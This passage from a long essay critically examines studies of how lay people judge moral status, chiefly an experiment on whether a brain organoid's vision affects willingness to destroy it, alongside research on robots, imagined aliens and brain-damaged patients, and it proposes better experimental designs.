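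Weaker suspicions of pain could remain in the data, because Ota and colleagues counted an answer about pain as wrong only if it was 5 or more. Someone who was undecided, or who moved from 1 to 3 on reading that the organoid could see, stayed in the analysis. We can estimate how large the effect of these suspicions would have to be to explain the effect of vision. Suppose that only pain matters, that stating it lowers the rating by D, and that the suspicion raised by sight alone lowers it by S. Sight adds nothing when the organoid is already in pain, so the main effect of vision is S/2. The main effect of pain is the average of D and D − S, which is D − S/2. In the data the effect of pain was about 1.9 times that of vision, so S would have to be about 0.7 of D.

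So suspicion of pain would have to lower the ratings 70% as much as a statement that the organoid feels pain. If people's objections rise in proportion to how likely they think pain is, and nobody suspects pain in the organoid without sensations, participants would have to think the seeing organoid about 70% likely to feel pain. Most people who thought so would have answered 5 or more, and Ota and colleagues would have removed them. Weak suspicion is therefore a poor explanation of an effect as large as they estimated.

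Hidden pain could still explain a smaller effect, and the true effect may be much smaller than the estimate. Objections to harming an entity also need not rise in proportion to the probability that it feels pain. A participant as cautious as Chalmers is about zombies might refuse to shock something with a 20% chance of feeling pain almost as firmly as something that certainly feels it. The lack of a detected interaction doesn't settle the question either, because the study could easily have missed one as small as hidden pain predicts.

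It is harder to rule out the related possibility that participants imagined the brightness as pleasant or unpleasant. They were told that the seeing organoid lacked "other sensations such as pain", but not that the brightness itself felt neutral. They could accept this description and still imagine an unpleasant glare or a comforting glow. The check questions would not have detected this, because they covered only whether the organoid could feel pain and brightness. This explanation also fits the absence of an interaction, since an unpleasant glare would make things worse for an organoid already in pain.

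The timing of the check questions also limits what we can learn from them. Participants answered them after rating four acts, including exposing the organoid to damaging stimuli such as electric shocks. Some may have formed a view about pain only when they read about the shocks, and others may have changed their minds by the time of the check.

Removing people on the basis of these answers may also have unbalanced the groups. Suppose that people who say an unfeeling organoid feels pain are generally protective and rate every act one point lower than others do. Removing them raises the average by 0.224 points for the organoid without sensations (26/116) and by 0.136 for the one that only sees (16/118). This adds about 0.09 points to the apparent effect of sight in organoids without pain, and half as much to the main effect. This is small compared with an estimated effect of up to a third of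 a point, but it favours Ota and colleagues' conclusion.

### Sight as a sign of a richer mind

Participants might also have taken sight as a sign that the organoid was aware of itself. Ota and colleagues admit that they can't exclude this, but they think it reasonable to prefer their own explanation without empirical evidence for the alternatives. But their study was unlikely to produce such evidence, because they didn't ask participants whether the organoid could think or was aware of itself.

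People often attribute minds to things on little evidence. Theriault and Young, in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, describe a 1944 film by Heider and Simmel in which a large triangle chases two smaller shapes. Viewers described a bully, a rescue and a fit of rage. In a more recent experiment by Waytz and colleagues, participants watched videos of robots, and those paid to predict a robot's next action attributed more of a mind to it than those who just watched. But in both cases people had behaviour to explain. The imagined organoid does nothing, so participants have less reason to think of it as an agent. They would have to supply the purpose themselves, perhaps because sight usually serves some purpose in animals.

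Even if participants did infer some intelligence, it might not have made them more protective. Theriault and Young point out that someone can attribute plans to a chess computer and still have no qualms about taking it apart and turning it into a toaster. But they also discuss Sytsma and Machery's finding that agency raises moral standing independently of the capacity to feel. If that is right, inferring a little intelligence from sight could slightly lower the ratings. It would lower them whether or not the organoid was in pain, so the lack of an interaction is no evidence against this explanation.

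Likeness to humans could also explain the effect, since an organoid that senses light sounds more like a complete brain than one that senses nothing. It counts against this explanation that only the organoid without sensations was described as resembling the human brain. But a phrase about cell shape and function may do less to make tissue seem human than being told that it can see.

### "Vision" and "brightness"

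Some descriptions denied the organoid "vision" and others gave it a feeling of "brightness". Ota and colleagues worry that this mismatch weakened the effect of sight, but the wording could also have strengthened it. The descriptions of seeing organoids began with "visual sensations" and mentioned brightness only in the next sentence, so some readers may have taken brightness as an example and pictured an organoid that sees shapes and colours. Their lower ratings would then be a response to a much richer experience than the glimmer that Lee and Chalmers argue about, and that richer experience might well matter to people who give no weight to a glimmer.

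"Feel brightness" is also an odd phrase. English speakers usually say they see brightness, and use "feel" for pain, warmth and moods, many of which are pleasant or unpleasant. The word may have suggested to participants that the light was pleasant or unpleasant too. This would hardly matter if the effect of vision were large, but the effect is small enough for the wording to make a difference.

Ota and colleagues suggest two remedies, stating the contrast explicitly or showing each participant several organoids. The first seems safer, because people who see the versions side by side can easily guess that sight is meant to matter and may adjust their ratings to look consistent.

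### When the moral judgement comes first

A moral judgement can also change what people believe about a mind. In *The Harm-Made Mind* (2013), Ward, Olsen and Wegner report four experiments in which people attributed more mind to a vegetative patient, a robot or a corpse if someone had intentionally harmed it. In one story, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, a nurse deliberately unplugs the food supply of a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Participants who read it attributed more mind to the patient than those who read that the nurse did her job satisfactorily.

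Swiderska and Kuester explain that Ward, Olsen and Wegner attribute this to people automatically completing a moral pair, assuming that if someone does harm, someone else must be there to suffer it. In *Seeing the mind of robots*, Kuster and Swiderska (2020) found something similar when they showed 253 participants pictures of human and robotic figures. Participants attributed more mind to visibly harmed figures, and the increase was associated with perceived pain and empathy.

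This process can't explain the effect of vision by itself. All of Ota and colleagues' participants rated the same four acts, so any real difference between the groups must start with the descriptions. But the process could have distorted the results when the researchers removed participants whose answers contradicted their descriptions. A participant who finds it repugnant to destroy any organoid might therefore come to believe that it must sense something, and answer the question about brightness accordingly. She would be removed if her description said the organoid couldn't see, but kept if it said the organoid could. The groups without sight would then lose some of their strongest objectors while the groups with sight kept theirs, making sight seem to matter more than it does.

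The comparison between 16 and 26 wrong answers about pain also looks less reassuring. In a fifth experiment, Ward, Olsen and Wegner found that harm led people to attribute less mind to victims who were conscious to begin with. If people treat organoids the same way, thinking about shocks and destruction would raise belief in pain for the organoid without sensations and lower it for the one that sees. The observed difference is in this direction. This is speculative, because participants rated types of act and read no story with a culprit. Still, some could have suspected pain while rating the acts and denied it a minute later.

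Creating an organoid doesn't obviously harm it, and Ota and colleagues found no sign that vision affected judgements of creation less than judgements of the other acts. This suggests that the effect of vision doesn't depend on thinking about harm. However, the statements came in random order, so about two thirds of participants had already read about shocks or destruction when they judged creation. The ratings of those who judged creation first would be a better test.

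### A robot that sees red but feels no pain

A more basic doubt is whether lay people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2010), Sytsma and Machery analysed answers from 603 people, 372 of whom had studied philosophy. Participants read about either a simple robot called Jimmy or an undergraduate called Timmy. In one story, the character picks out a red box and puts it in front of a door. In the other, the red box gives the character an electric shock, and the character doesn't try to move it again. Participants then rated whether Jimmy or Timmy saw red, or felt pain, from 1 (clearly no) to 7 (clearly yes).

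| Average answer | Student saw red | Student felt pain | Robot saw red | Robot felt pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-philosophers | 5.98 | 6.15 | 5.15 | 2.54 |
| Philosophers | 5.90 | 6.44 | 3.48 | 2.02 |

Philosophers tended to deny that the robot saw red or felt pain, as we would expect if they regard both as conscious experiences and think that a simple robot has none. Non-philosophers said that it saw red but denied that it felt pain. Sytsma and Machery infer that ordinary people don't put seeing red and feeling pain in the same category, and so don't share the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness. The two groups differ less sharply than this suggests, since philosophers also found it easier to believe that the robot saw red than that it felt pain.

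This finding gives Ota and colleagues some support. People readily believe that a robot can see without concluding that it can suffer, so they don't seem to infer pain from sight alone. The comparison is imperfect, because people may expect pain in living human tissue but not in a machine.

In another way, it is a serious problem for them. If people can say that a robot sees without thinking it is conscious, they can say the same of an organoid. Participants who read that an organoid has visual sensations may have pictured tissue that registers light, and objected to destroying it because it has that ability. The effect of vision would then come from the value they place on perceiving, whether or not the organoid's perception is conscious.

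Sytsma and Machery first proposed that people sort mental states by valence. On this view, people deny that robots feel pain because pain is unpleasant, but accept that robots see red because seeing red is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They tested this with smells. Non-philosophers were neutral on whether the robot smelled banana (4.11) or vomit (4.15), but tended to agree that it smelled isoamyl acetate (5.31). Isoamyl acetate smells of banana, but few people would recognise the name or associate it with anything pleasant or unpleasant. The evidence is weak, because the differences between the unfamiliar smell and the other two were only narrowly significant (p = 0.02 and 0.04) and the overall analysis found no effect of the type of smell.

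If people do tie subjective experience to valence, the effect of vision has two likely explanations. Either participants valued the ability to see brightness but didn't regard seeing it as an experience, or they did regard it as an experience because they imagined the light as pleasant or unpleasant. Neither explanation would support the claim that people value consciousness without valence.

But Sytsma himself has given up the valence account. In *Revisiting the Valence Account* (Sytsma, 2013), he presents new evidence against it and suggests that lay people regard colours and pains as qualities of things outside the mind. He explains in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that people think there is red for the robot to see but no pain for it to feel. Participants would likewise think that the brightness belongs to the lamp and that the organoid is in contact with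 that brightness. They might care about this contact with the world without thinking about an inner experience.

### Does "saw" mean conscious seeing?

*Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* (Wyrwa, 2022) reports that the robot finding was replicated in a large project that repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) also replicated it, even when they asked whether the robot was "experiencing red".

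The interpretation of this finding is more controversial, because "saw red" may be ambiguous. Non-philosophers might have meant that the robot detected the colour, while philosophers might have meant that it consciously experienced red. Fiala, Arico and Nichols tested this by letting participants choose from several statements, including that the robot "detected" or "saw" green. 7 out of 25 people chose "saw" for the robot, compared with 16 out of 28 for the human.

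Sytsma noticed that only half of their participants said the human "detected" green, although the human plainly had, and suspected that the list of statements was skewing people's answers. He ran four new studies in which he gradually made the statements parallel, changed their order and finally left out "detected". The share of people who said that the robot saw the colour rose from 42% in the first study to significantly more than half in the last.

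This shows that people don't use "saw" just for lack of a better word, since they could also choose "located" and "identified". But it leaves open what they mean by "saw". Someone who has the concept of conscious seeing could still use the word for a machine with a camera, as we do when we say that an automatic door sees us coming.

Wyrwa objects more broadly that seeing red and feeling pain share features other than being conscious. Both are automatic, for example, and both provide information that may matter for survival. A study limited to these two states therefore can't show whether lay people have a concept of what all conscious states share. He argues that researchers would have to cover every type of conscious state, including emotions, mental images and thoughts, and compare them with mental states that aren't conscious. No study has done this, so he considers the question open.

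Wyrwa's objection also applies to the organoid experiment. An organoid that feels brightness or pain reacts to something that happens to it, and the organoid without sensations apparently doesn't, so participants may have objected to destroying responsive tissue.

Ota and colleagues could reply that people can be influenced by whether an entity is conscious without having the concept of consciousness, just as a change of key can move a listener who doesn't know what a key is. This is true, but it doesn't show that consciousness influenced judgements in their study. Their descriptions varied the ability to register light along with the experience of it, so the effect could have come from that ability instead.

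Wyrwa reports a different reply from Chalmers, who suggests that even if people lack a general concept of consciousness, they may have separate concepts of what it is like to see, to be in pain and so on. In that case participants could have valued the organoid's conscious sight without a view about consciousness as such. This would fit the pattern in which each kind of experience has its own weight, and it would explain why sight still seemed to matter when the organoid was in pain. But it would support a narrower claim than the one Ota and colleagues make, because we could infer nothing from it about smell or hearing.

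### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The most helpful comparison would be between an organoid that sees and one that responds to light in exactly the same way but experiences nothing. Sytsma and Machery similarly had the robot and the student behave alike, so that differences in people's answers could not come from differences in behaviour.

The descriptions of both organoids could include the sentence "Its cells send different signals in light and in darkness." One would then say that the organoid feels nothing, and the other that it has a faint experience of brightness, which it finds neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A third organoid would neither respond to light nor experience anything. Other groups would read about an organoid that hears a steady tone or smells an unfamiliar chemical, again without liking or disliking it. Each description would have a version with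 pain and a version without, and either all or none would mention resemblance to the human brain.

The explanations predict different changes in the permissibility ratings, relative to the ratings for an otherwise identical organoid that neither responds to light nor smells anything.

| What drives the effect | Responds to light, feels nothing | Feels neutral brightness | Feels neutral brightness and pain | Smells an unfamiliar chemical |
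|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bare presence of consciousness | No change | Lower | No change | Lower |
| Each kind of experience, with its own weight | No change | Lower | Lower | Lower, perhaps by a different amount |
| Suspicion of pain | Lower only if people suspect pain | Lower only if people suspect pain | No change | Lower only if people suspect pain |
| An imagined glare or pleasant glow | No change | No change, if people accept that it is neutral | No change, if people accept that it is neutral | No change |
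| The ability to perceive, or the intelligence it suggests | Lower | Equally lower | Lower | Lower, perhaps less than for sight |

Telling people that the organoid enjoys the light would provide a check on the fourth row. If they already imagine this, their ratings should hardly change. If they accept that the brightness is neutral, and care about valence, they should become less willing to destroy the organoid.

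Researchers could test the role of suspected pain by varying the chance of pain directly. Some participants would read about an organoid that has no sight and a stated chance of feeling pain, such as 0%, 10%, 30% or 100%. Their ratings would show how strongly people object at each level of risk, and whether they object almost as strongly to a small risk as to certain pain. Participants in the other groups would estimate the chance of pain themselves. If they put it at 10% for the organoid that feels neutral brightness, but object to destroying it as much as others object at 30%, suspicion of pain could explain only part of their objection.

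Half of the participants should give these estimates before the moral ratings and half afterwards, because asking about pain first can suggest that the organoid feels it, and making a moral judgement first can change the estimates. Participants should also estimate how likely it is that the organoid is aware of itself or can think. The main analysis should include everyone who reads the descriptions attentively, whatever they believe about the organoid, so that the groups stay comparable.

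Such a study would have to be large. In the original experiment, vision changed people's average ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference that size between two organoids, researchers would need about 365 people in each group. Small effects that only just reach significance are often overestimates, and if the true difference is half as large, each group would need about 1,460 people. A first study could therefore test just the two organoids that respond to light in the same way, one with an experience of neutral brightness and one without. If people objected more to destroying the one with the experience, its ability to register light could not be the reason. It would then be worth paying for the larger study to find out whether they objected because they suspected it could feel pain.

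## Judgements about imaginary aliens and brain-damaged patients

In the organoid experiment, people became slightly less willing to allow the use or destruction of a piece of tissue if they read that it could sense light. If they were responding to experience itself, their judgements should shift in a similar way for other beings, and when lives are at stake. Researchers have asked people which of two groups of aliens to rescue from a fire, and whether doctors may let brain-damaged patients die. Both kinds of study compare beings that seem more conscious with beings that seem less so, though neither rules out pleasure and pain the way the vision-only case is meant to.

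### Ten aliens or sixteen

*Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments* (Mazor, Risoli and colleagues) reports three experiments with 652 English-speaking adults. Participants read about a distant planet where scientists had sorted the alien species into eight pairs. The species in each pair were almost identical. In one pair, for example, both could see, but only one could tell very similar shades of red apart. Participants then imagined that a fire had trapped a group of each species and that the scientists could save only one group. They chose which group to save, then rated how conscious each species was.

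Each participant's answer set the group sizes for the next participant, so that the choices would show how strongly people favoured a species as well as which one they favoured. The group with the feature of interest, such as fine colour vision, always had 10 members. The other group also had 10 for the first participant. If that person saved the aliens with the feature, the next participant chose between 10 with it and 11 without it. If not, the next choice was between 10 with it and 9 without it. The size of the second group climbs while most people favour the feature, and levels off when the group is so large that about half of them would save it.

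In the second experiment, participants gave 10 aliens with fine colour vision the same weight, on average, as 16.20 aliens that could not tell similar shades apart.

That figure describes the sample as a whole and may not match any individual participant's view. Suppose that 46% of participants always save the aliens with better colour vision, however many others die, and that the remaining 54% ignore colour vision, always saving the larger group and tossing a coin when the groups are equal. In the long run the chain will average about 16, although no participant thinks that one alien is worth 1.6 of another.

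### Vision, planning and self-awareness

The first experiment had 50 participants in five chains of 10. Each pair of species differed in two ways. For the mental features, both differences were behaviours that some researchers treat as signs of consciousness in animals. For richer vision, the behaviours were telling similar reds apart and learning that a flash of light predicts a treat even when the treat comes a second later. The chains ended at an average of 14.40 for richer vision, 13.60 for planning ahead, 13.60 for combining information from different senses or from both eyes, 12.00 for a richer evaluation of good and bad, and 11.60 for self-awareness.

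Ten answers are too few for a chain to level off, so we can read these numbers as votes rather than exchange rates. Each choice moves a chain one step up or down, so five chains with an average endpoint of 14.40 contain 36 choices for the aliens with richer vision and 14 against. An average of 12.00 means 30 for and 20 against. Six more people out of 50 therefore favoured vision than favoured evaluation, a difference that could easily be luck.

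In the second experiment, 212 people formed two chains of more than 100 each, long enough to level off. Each pair now differed in only one way, and participants no longer read what scientists thought the behaviour measured.

| Feature of the group of 10 | Size of the other group at which choices balanced |
|---|---|
| Tells very similar shades of red apart | 16.20 |
| Links a light with a treat that comes a second later | 14.63 |
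| Wipes off dirt it sees on its face in a mirror | 12.57 |
| Has DNA with the same building blocks as human DNA | 12.18 |
| Has eyes side by side, not one above the other | 11.08 |
| Has red blood, not yellow | 10.89 |
| Has two limbs, not five | 10.07 |
| Hides when caught stealing food | 9.72 |

The number for mirror recognition is the least certain, because one chain averaged 13.62 and the other 11.52. Hiding after a theft is another common sign of self-awareness, but it didn't help the aliens at all. Participants may have had mixed feelings about it, because an alien that hides seems to understand what others think of it but may also look guilty or sly.

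The third experiment repeated the second with 390 new people, and this time the researchers registered their plan in advance. The numbers were significantly above 10 for every feature except hiding and the number of limbs. The researchers departed from the plan in one respect, using a more cautious test because neighbouring answers in a chain depend on each other. *Dimensions of Moral Status*, an earlier abstract of two of the studies, had already reported the main pattern, that signs of rich visual processing counted for more than signs of self-awareness.

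Even having eyes side by side gave the aliens a significant advantage in the third experiment, though hardly anyone would defend that as a moral principle. People who have to choose between two nearly identical groups may use any difference they can find, so a number slightly above 10 is weak evidence of what they think matters. The advantage of fine colour vision is too large to dismiss this way.

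### Did people save the aliens they thought more conscious?

Features that made aliens seem more conscious generally also made people more likely to save them. Mazor and colleagues measured this relationship with correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the features, plotted by their effects on perceived consciousness and on the choice to save, fall exactly on a rising straight line.

| Experiment | All features | Without the self-awareness features |
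|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Second | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Third | 0.69 | 0.99 |

The correlations in the right-hand column are striking, but each rests on the averages of only six or seven features. In the first two experiments, the researchers also decided to leave out self-awareness only afterwards. For the third, they preregistered a test that compared all the ways of dropping two of the eight features, and dropping mirror recognition and hiding gave the best fit.

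In the last two experiments, recognising oneself in a mirror raised the consciousness ratings more than anything else did, but fine colour vision had a stronger effect on whom people saved. Participants evidently did not just save whichever species they would call more conscious. The researchers deliberately left "conscious" undefined, so some participants may have taken it to mean self-aware or clever. If so, their ratings are only a rough guide to whether they thought there was something it is like to be one of these aliens.

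Another doubt is that participants chose whom to save before they rated consciousness, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify the choice. For instance, those who saved the aliens with human-like DNA rated them as more conscious than the other species, while those who let them die reported no difference. The first group may have saved these aliens because they seemed more conscious, but the second group may have played down a difference that would have made their decision uncomfortable.

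Another preregistered experiment tested whether beliefs about consciousness explain the preference for human-like biology. The 502 participants could save 11 aliens with green blood, 10 with yellow blood or 10 with red blood. The researchers told half of them that all three species were equally conscious and experienced the world in exactly the same way. They told the other half only that all three kinds of blood were the same temperature. If people favour red blood because they take it as a sign of consciousness, telling them that the species are equally conscious should remove the preference.

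Telling people that the species were equally conscious did not make them less likely to save the red-blooded aliens. Of the 251 people who read this, 29 saved the red-blooded aliens, compared with 23 of the 251 in the other group. Only 5 people in the whole experiment saved the yellow-blooded ones. The test was not very sensitive, because 445 participants saved the largest group. Still, the result does not support the claim in the same paper's abstract that beliefs about consciousness partly explain why human-like biology matters to people.

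Nobody has run the corresponding test for vision. If people still favoured the aliens with fine colour vision after learning that both species were equally conscious, they would have to value something about those aliens other than consciousness.

### Richer sight is not the same as sight

The alien experiments don't repeat the organoid result, because all the aliens could see. Both species in the colour pair were described as "able to see things and to learn simple rules", and in the second experiment the average consciousness rating was about 72 out of 100. Participants were comparing richer with poorer vision in beings that most of them considered conscious. Someone who thinks any consciousness counts equally has no reason to prefer either species and should save the larger group.

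If the choices were about experience at all, they suggest that some people give more weight to richer experience. The organoid experiment couldn't detect this, because it included nothing richer than brightness. But participants may have saved the better observers because they seemed cleverer, since telling similar reds apart is a skill and learning about a delayed treat takes memory. Mazor and colleagues cite earlier research in which people objected more to eating an animal or alien if they read that it was intelligent. In the organoid experiment, too, some people may have inferred intelligence from an organoid's response to light.

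The experiments don't rule out valence either. All the aliens fed on sweet berries, and the species that could connect a light with a later treat could presumably look forward to it. A participant who cares only about pleasure and pain could reasonably expect this species to have more pleasure to lose. Finer colour vision might also help an alien enjoy its surroundings.

The first experiment does not show that vision matters more to people than valence. In the pair that differed in evaluation, both species had good and bad moods, liked sweet berries and disliked the cold. They differed in how these feelings affected their behaviour. As a room cooled, one species stayed until 8 degrees if the berries were sweet but left at 12 degrees if they weren't, while the other always left at 12. The second species may dislike the cold just as much. A fair comparison would need aliens that cannot feel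 anything pleasant or unpleasant, and the study included none. The longer experiments also omitted the evaluation pair, so its 12.00 comes only from the short chains.

### When consciousness is a reason to let someone die

As far as participants knew, every alien in the fire had a life worth saving. We can't assume this about patients with severe brain damage. A patient in a vegetative state has periods of sleep and wakefulness but shows no awareness of herself or her surroundings. A patient in a minimally conscious state shows some signs of awareness, such as following an object with her eyes or occasionally obeying a simple command. Locked-in patients are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, and most of them communicate by moving their eyes, which patients with total locked-in syndrome can't do.

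The brain scans of the patient who imagined playing tennis made it hard to rely on outward signs to judge whether a patient is aware. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, many later studies have found hidden awareness in a minority of patients diagnosed as vegetative. Many people would see such a discovery as a strong reason to keep the patient alive.

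Kahane and Savulescu (2009), in *Brain Damage and the Moral Significance of Consciousness*, question this. They hold that phenomenal consciousness is the morally relevant kind, but argue that having it might give us stronger reasons not to prolong a patient's life. Wilkinson, Kahane and colleagues (2009), in *Functional neuroimaging and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment from vegetative patients*, explain how this could be. Brain imaging strongly suggests that minimally conscious patients feel pain, though they can hardly tell anyone about it. Continued treatment can therefore make them suffer, which it cannot do to a patient with no experience. In this respect, being minimally conscious may be much worse than being vegetative.

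Kahane and Savulescu add that the reasons against prolonging life might be even stronger when a patient retains significant cognitive function. Wilkinson and colleagues compare being completely locked in to the worst form of solitary confinement. They also mention a survey in which locked-in patients rated their mental wellbeing about as highly as other people of the same age did, but those patients could still communicate.

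None of this shows that treatment should stop, because Wilkinson and colleagues also find reasons to continue it. They point out that a conscious patient may enjoy having her family around her, and that minimally conscious patients have a better chance of recovery than vegetative ones.

The argument has angered some readers. First Things' *Resurrecting the “Useless Eater” Approach to Health Care* quotes a passage in which Kahane and Savulescu accept that a minimally conscious patient probably feels pleasure and pain, and gains something by living longer. But because she lacks self-consciousness and any desire to keep living, they doubt that an earlier death would harm her much, and they think the cost of her care may then count against prolonging her life. The article accuses them of reviving the idea that some disabled people are "useless eaters". Someone who values every human life equally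 will reject the passage even if its claims about consciousness are correct.

Two people who both think that a conscious patient matters for her own sake can disagree about withdrawing treatment, because one wants to protect her life and the other wants to end her suffering. We therefore can't use opposition to withdrawal in a survey to measure the moral status people attribute to her. The same problem may affect judgements about destroying an organoid that feels pain, since some people might see destroying it as a mercy.

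### What lay people think about withdrawing treatment

Gipson, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Attitudes of Lay People to Withdrawal of Treatment in Brain Damaged Patients*, surveyed 199 US residents online. The survey described the patients' conditions without their medical names, partly because "vegetative" has unpleasant associations, and used labels such as "awakedness without awareness". Participants said on a seven-point scale whether it is morally acceptable to end a patient's life by stopping treatment, and then whether they would want to be kept alive in the same condition. The table shows the percentages who clearly supported or opposed withdrawal, meaning they chose one of the two points at either end of the scale.

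| Patient's condition | Acceptable in general | Not acceptable in general | Would want withdrawal for oneself | Would not want it for oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetative | 40.2 | 17.6 | 64.2 | 14.1 |
| Minimally conscious | 20.6 | 41.2 | 41.4 | 22.2 |
| Locked-in | 25.3 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 25.3 |
| Totally locked-in | 35.2 | 26.6 | 55.8 | 17.1 |

About 40% of participants had no strong opinion on each of the general questions. Among the rest, only half as many people accepted withdrawal for a minimally conscious patient as for a vegetative one (first two rows), which seems to suggest that consciousness makes people less willing to accept withdrawal.

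The last two rows don't fit this explanation. A totally locked-in patient is as conscious as other locked-in patients and far more conscious than a minimally conscious one. Yet 35% accepted withdrawal for the totally locked-in patient, compared with 25% for the locked-in patient and 21% for the minimally conscious one. If people were more protective of more conscious patients, they should have been most reluctant to accept withdrawal for both kinds of locked-in patient. They may instead have been thinking of how dreadful it would be to be fully aware and unable to communicate with anyone, which is close to Kahane and Savulescu's argument.

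Nearly one in five participants rejected withdrawal even for the vegetative patient, who showed no awareness. They may have doubted the diagnosis or hoped for a recovery, but the result also fits the finding of *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions* that people sometimes give moral status to entities without consciousness.

### The values behind the answers

Participants also rated the importance of various considerations in these decisions from 1 to 7. The presence of consciousness had the highest average rating, 6.59. Autonomy, or the patient's right to decide, followed at 6.18, then the ability to interact with others (6.10), avoiding suffering (5.83), dignity (5.82) and the patient's best interests (5.72). The fair distribution of medical resources averaged 3.82, and the sanctity of life 3.19.

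The high rating for consciousness doesn't show why participants consider it important, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people care about consciousness itself. One participant may give it a 7 because they think any experience is valuable and a conscious patient should therefore be kept alive. Another may give the same rating because they think nobody can suffer or enjoy anything without consciousness. A person could even rate it highly as a reason for stopping treatment.

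Participants who gave more weight to suffering tended to be more willing to accept withdrawal (a correlation of 0.42), as did those who stressed quality of life (0.57) or dignity (0.47). Belief in the sanctity of life was correlated with opposition (−0.52). Gipson and colleagues caution that participants may have chosen these values afterwards to justify their answers.

People may think differently about patients who have something to lose. The survey included the footbridge dilemma, in which you can save five people from an oncoming vehicle only by pushing a bystander into its path. Those who were more willing to push him were also somewhat more willing to accept withdrawing treatment from minimally conscious and locked-in patients, but not from vegetative ones. Perhaps they saw withdrawal as a sacrifice that something else could outweigh when the patient was conscious, and as no sacrifice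 when the patient was vegetative. This is only a guess, because the correlations were weak (0.22 or less) and Gipson and colleagues had expected one in the vegetative case too.

### The patient's own wishes

For every condition, participants were more likely to want treatment withdrawn from themselves than to call withdrawal acceptable in general. For a minimally conscious state, about 21% called withdrawal acceptable and 41% wanted it for themselves. *Citizen attitudes to non-treatment decision making*, a Norwegian survey, cites a larger gap among European health professionals, of whom 28% agreed with withdrawing treatment from minimally conscious patients but 67% would not wish to be kept alive in that state.

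Part of the gap may come from the order of the questions, because Gipson and colleagues always asked the general question first. Imagining one's own case is also more vivid. A more obvious difference is that respondents know what they would want for themselves but aren't told what the patient wanted. Someone who would choose not to live in a minimally conscious state can consistently refuse to make that choice for a stranger.

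Gipson and colleagues also described a real British case, *W v. M*, in which a court refused to let a family end the treatment of a minimally conscious woman. Before her injury, she had said that she did not want to depend on others. 47% of participants thought that her treatment should stop, more than twice as many as had accepted withdrawal for minimally conscious patients in general. Her level of consciousness can't explain the increase, because the patient in the general question had the same level.

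An Italian study, *Attitudes Towards End-of-Life Decisions and the Subjective Concepts of Consciousness* (Lotto, Manfrinati and colleagues, 2012), provides similar evidence. In it, 202 students each read about one patient, who was vegetative, minimally conscious, locked-in or terminally ill. Every patient had either asked not to be kept alive in that condition or refused further treatment. Students rated how appropriate it was to respect this wish on a scale from 0 to 100. After adjustment for differences in students' moral principles, ratings for the vegetative and locked-in patients differed by only about 11 points. The ratings depended far more on how strongly students believed in a person's right to choose than on the patient's condition.

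The students also rated how dead or alive the patient seemed. They rated the vegetative patient as the most dead, about 48 points above the terminally ill patient, followed by the locked-in patient at about 33 points above and the minimally conscious patient at about 26. Lotto and colleagues suggest that some people equate being alive with being aware. That can't be the whole explanation, because locked-in patients are fully conscious. The students may have been thinking partly of what a paralysed person can no longer do.

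### Why the patients do not settle the question

To learn whether people value consciousness apart from valence, we would have to compare a patient who has no experience with one who has only neutral experiences. The vegetative and minimally conscious patients differ in much more than that. The minimally conscious patient can probably feel pain and pleasure, has some chance of improving and may respond to visitors. Wilkinson and colleagues say they take consciousness to include the capacity to suffer. This is reasonable for a paper about medical decisions, but it means someone who cares only about valence could agree with everything they say about consciousness.

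People are more reluctant to let minimally conscious patients die than vegetative ones, but we can't tell whether this is because they think minimally conscious patients are better off. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss of Cognitive Capacities?* reports that in earlier research people considered a chronic minimally conscious state worse than a vegetative one. Yet Gipson's participants were less likely to want their own treatment withdrawn if they were minimally conscious than if they were vegetative. They may have hoped to recover, or thought that a little awareness of their family would be worth some pain.

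A more useful survey could borrow Smithies's example of the single unchanging tone. Researchers could describe one patient who hears only this tone and finds it neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and another who experiences nothing. They would tell participants that neither patient can recover or respond to anyone, and that nobody knows what either would have wanted. If participants were less willing to withdraw treatment from the patient who hears the tone, and believed that she didn't mind it, that would be better evidence than any existing patient survey provides.

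Even then, the result might not carry over to an organoid. Both patients are human beings with families and a past, so most people will think they matter whether or not they experience anything. The tone could only add to this existing concern, whereas sensing light may be the only reason people have to care about an organoid.

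## What lay judgements can show about moral status and policy

If a better study confirmed that people object to destroying an organoid merely because it sees, philosophers who think that only valence counts could accept the finding but reply that people are mistaken. Ota and colleagues argue that this reply would weaken the case for the Neutral View, which relies on the same kind of evidence.

### A provisional justification

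Lee defended the Neutral View with his own intuition about the creature that sees only brightness. Ota and colleagues argue that if his intuition is evidence, so are other people's, which seem to support the opposite view. They conclude that the result casts doubt on the claim that an organoid's moral status depends only on valence. In their view, it also gives us some reason to accept the rival claim, that consciousness counts apart from its valence, unless stronger reasons count against it. They allow that the benefits of medical research, or intuitions about other cases, might provide such reasons.

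The argument is less of a problem for Lee than it seems. He compared the value of two worlds, whereas the participants judged acts. He also thinks that Zero, his hypothetical being that sees only grey, has moral status even though its experience isn't good in itself. So he could keep the Neutral View and still agree that we have a reason not to destroy a seeing organoid. The argument is a bigger problem for Smithies, because he holds that nobody wrongs the Blob by destroying it, and the participants rated an act of this kind.

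### What did most people think?

The experiment can't show whether most people disagree with these philosophers. Each participant read about only one organoid, so we don't know whose ratings would have changed if the organoid had been able to see. Suppose that sight lowers the average rating by a quarter of a point, which the published figures allow. Every participant might rate one of the four acts a point lower, or one participant in 24 might go from 7 to 1 on all four acts while the other 23 ignore sight. Either would produce that drop, but in the second case almost everyone would be responding as if only valence counted.

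On average, every group found it permissible to use the organoids in research, and sight made people approve only a little less. The ratings therefore don't show that most people think it wrong to use a seeing organoid.

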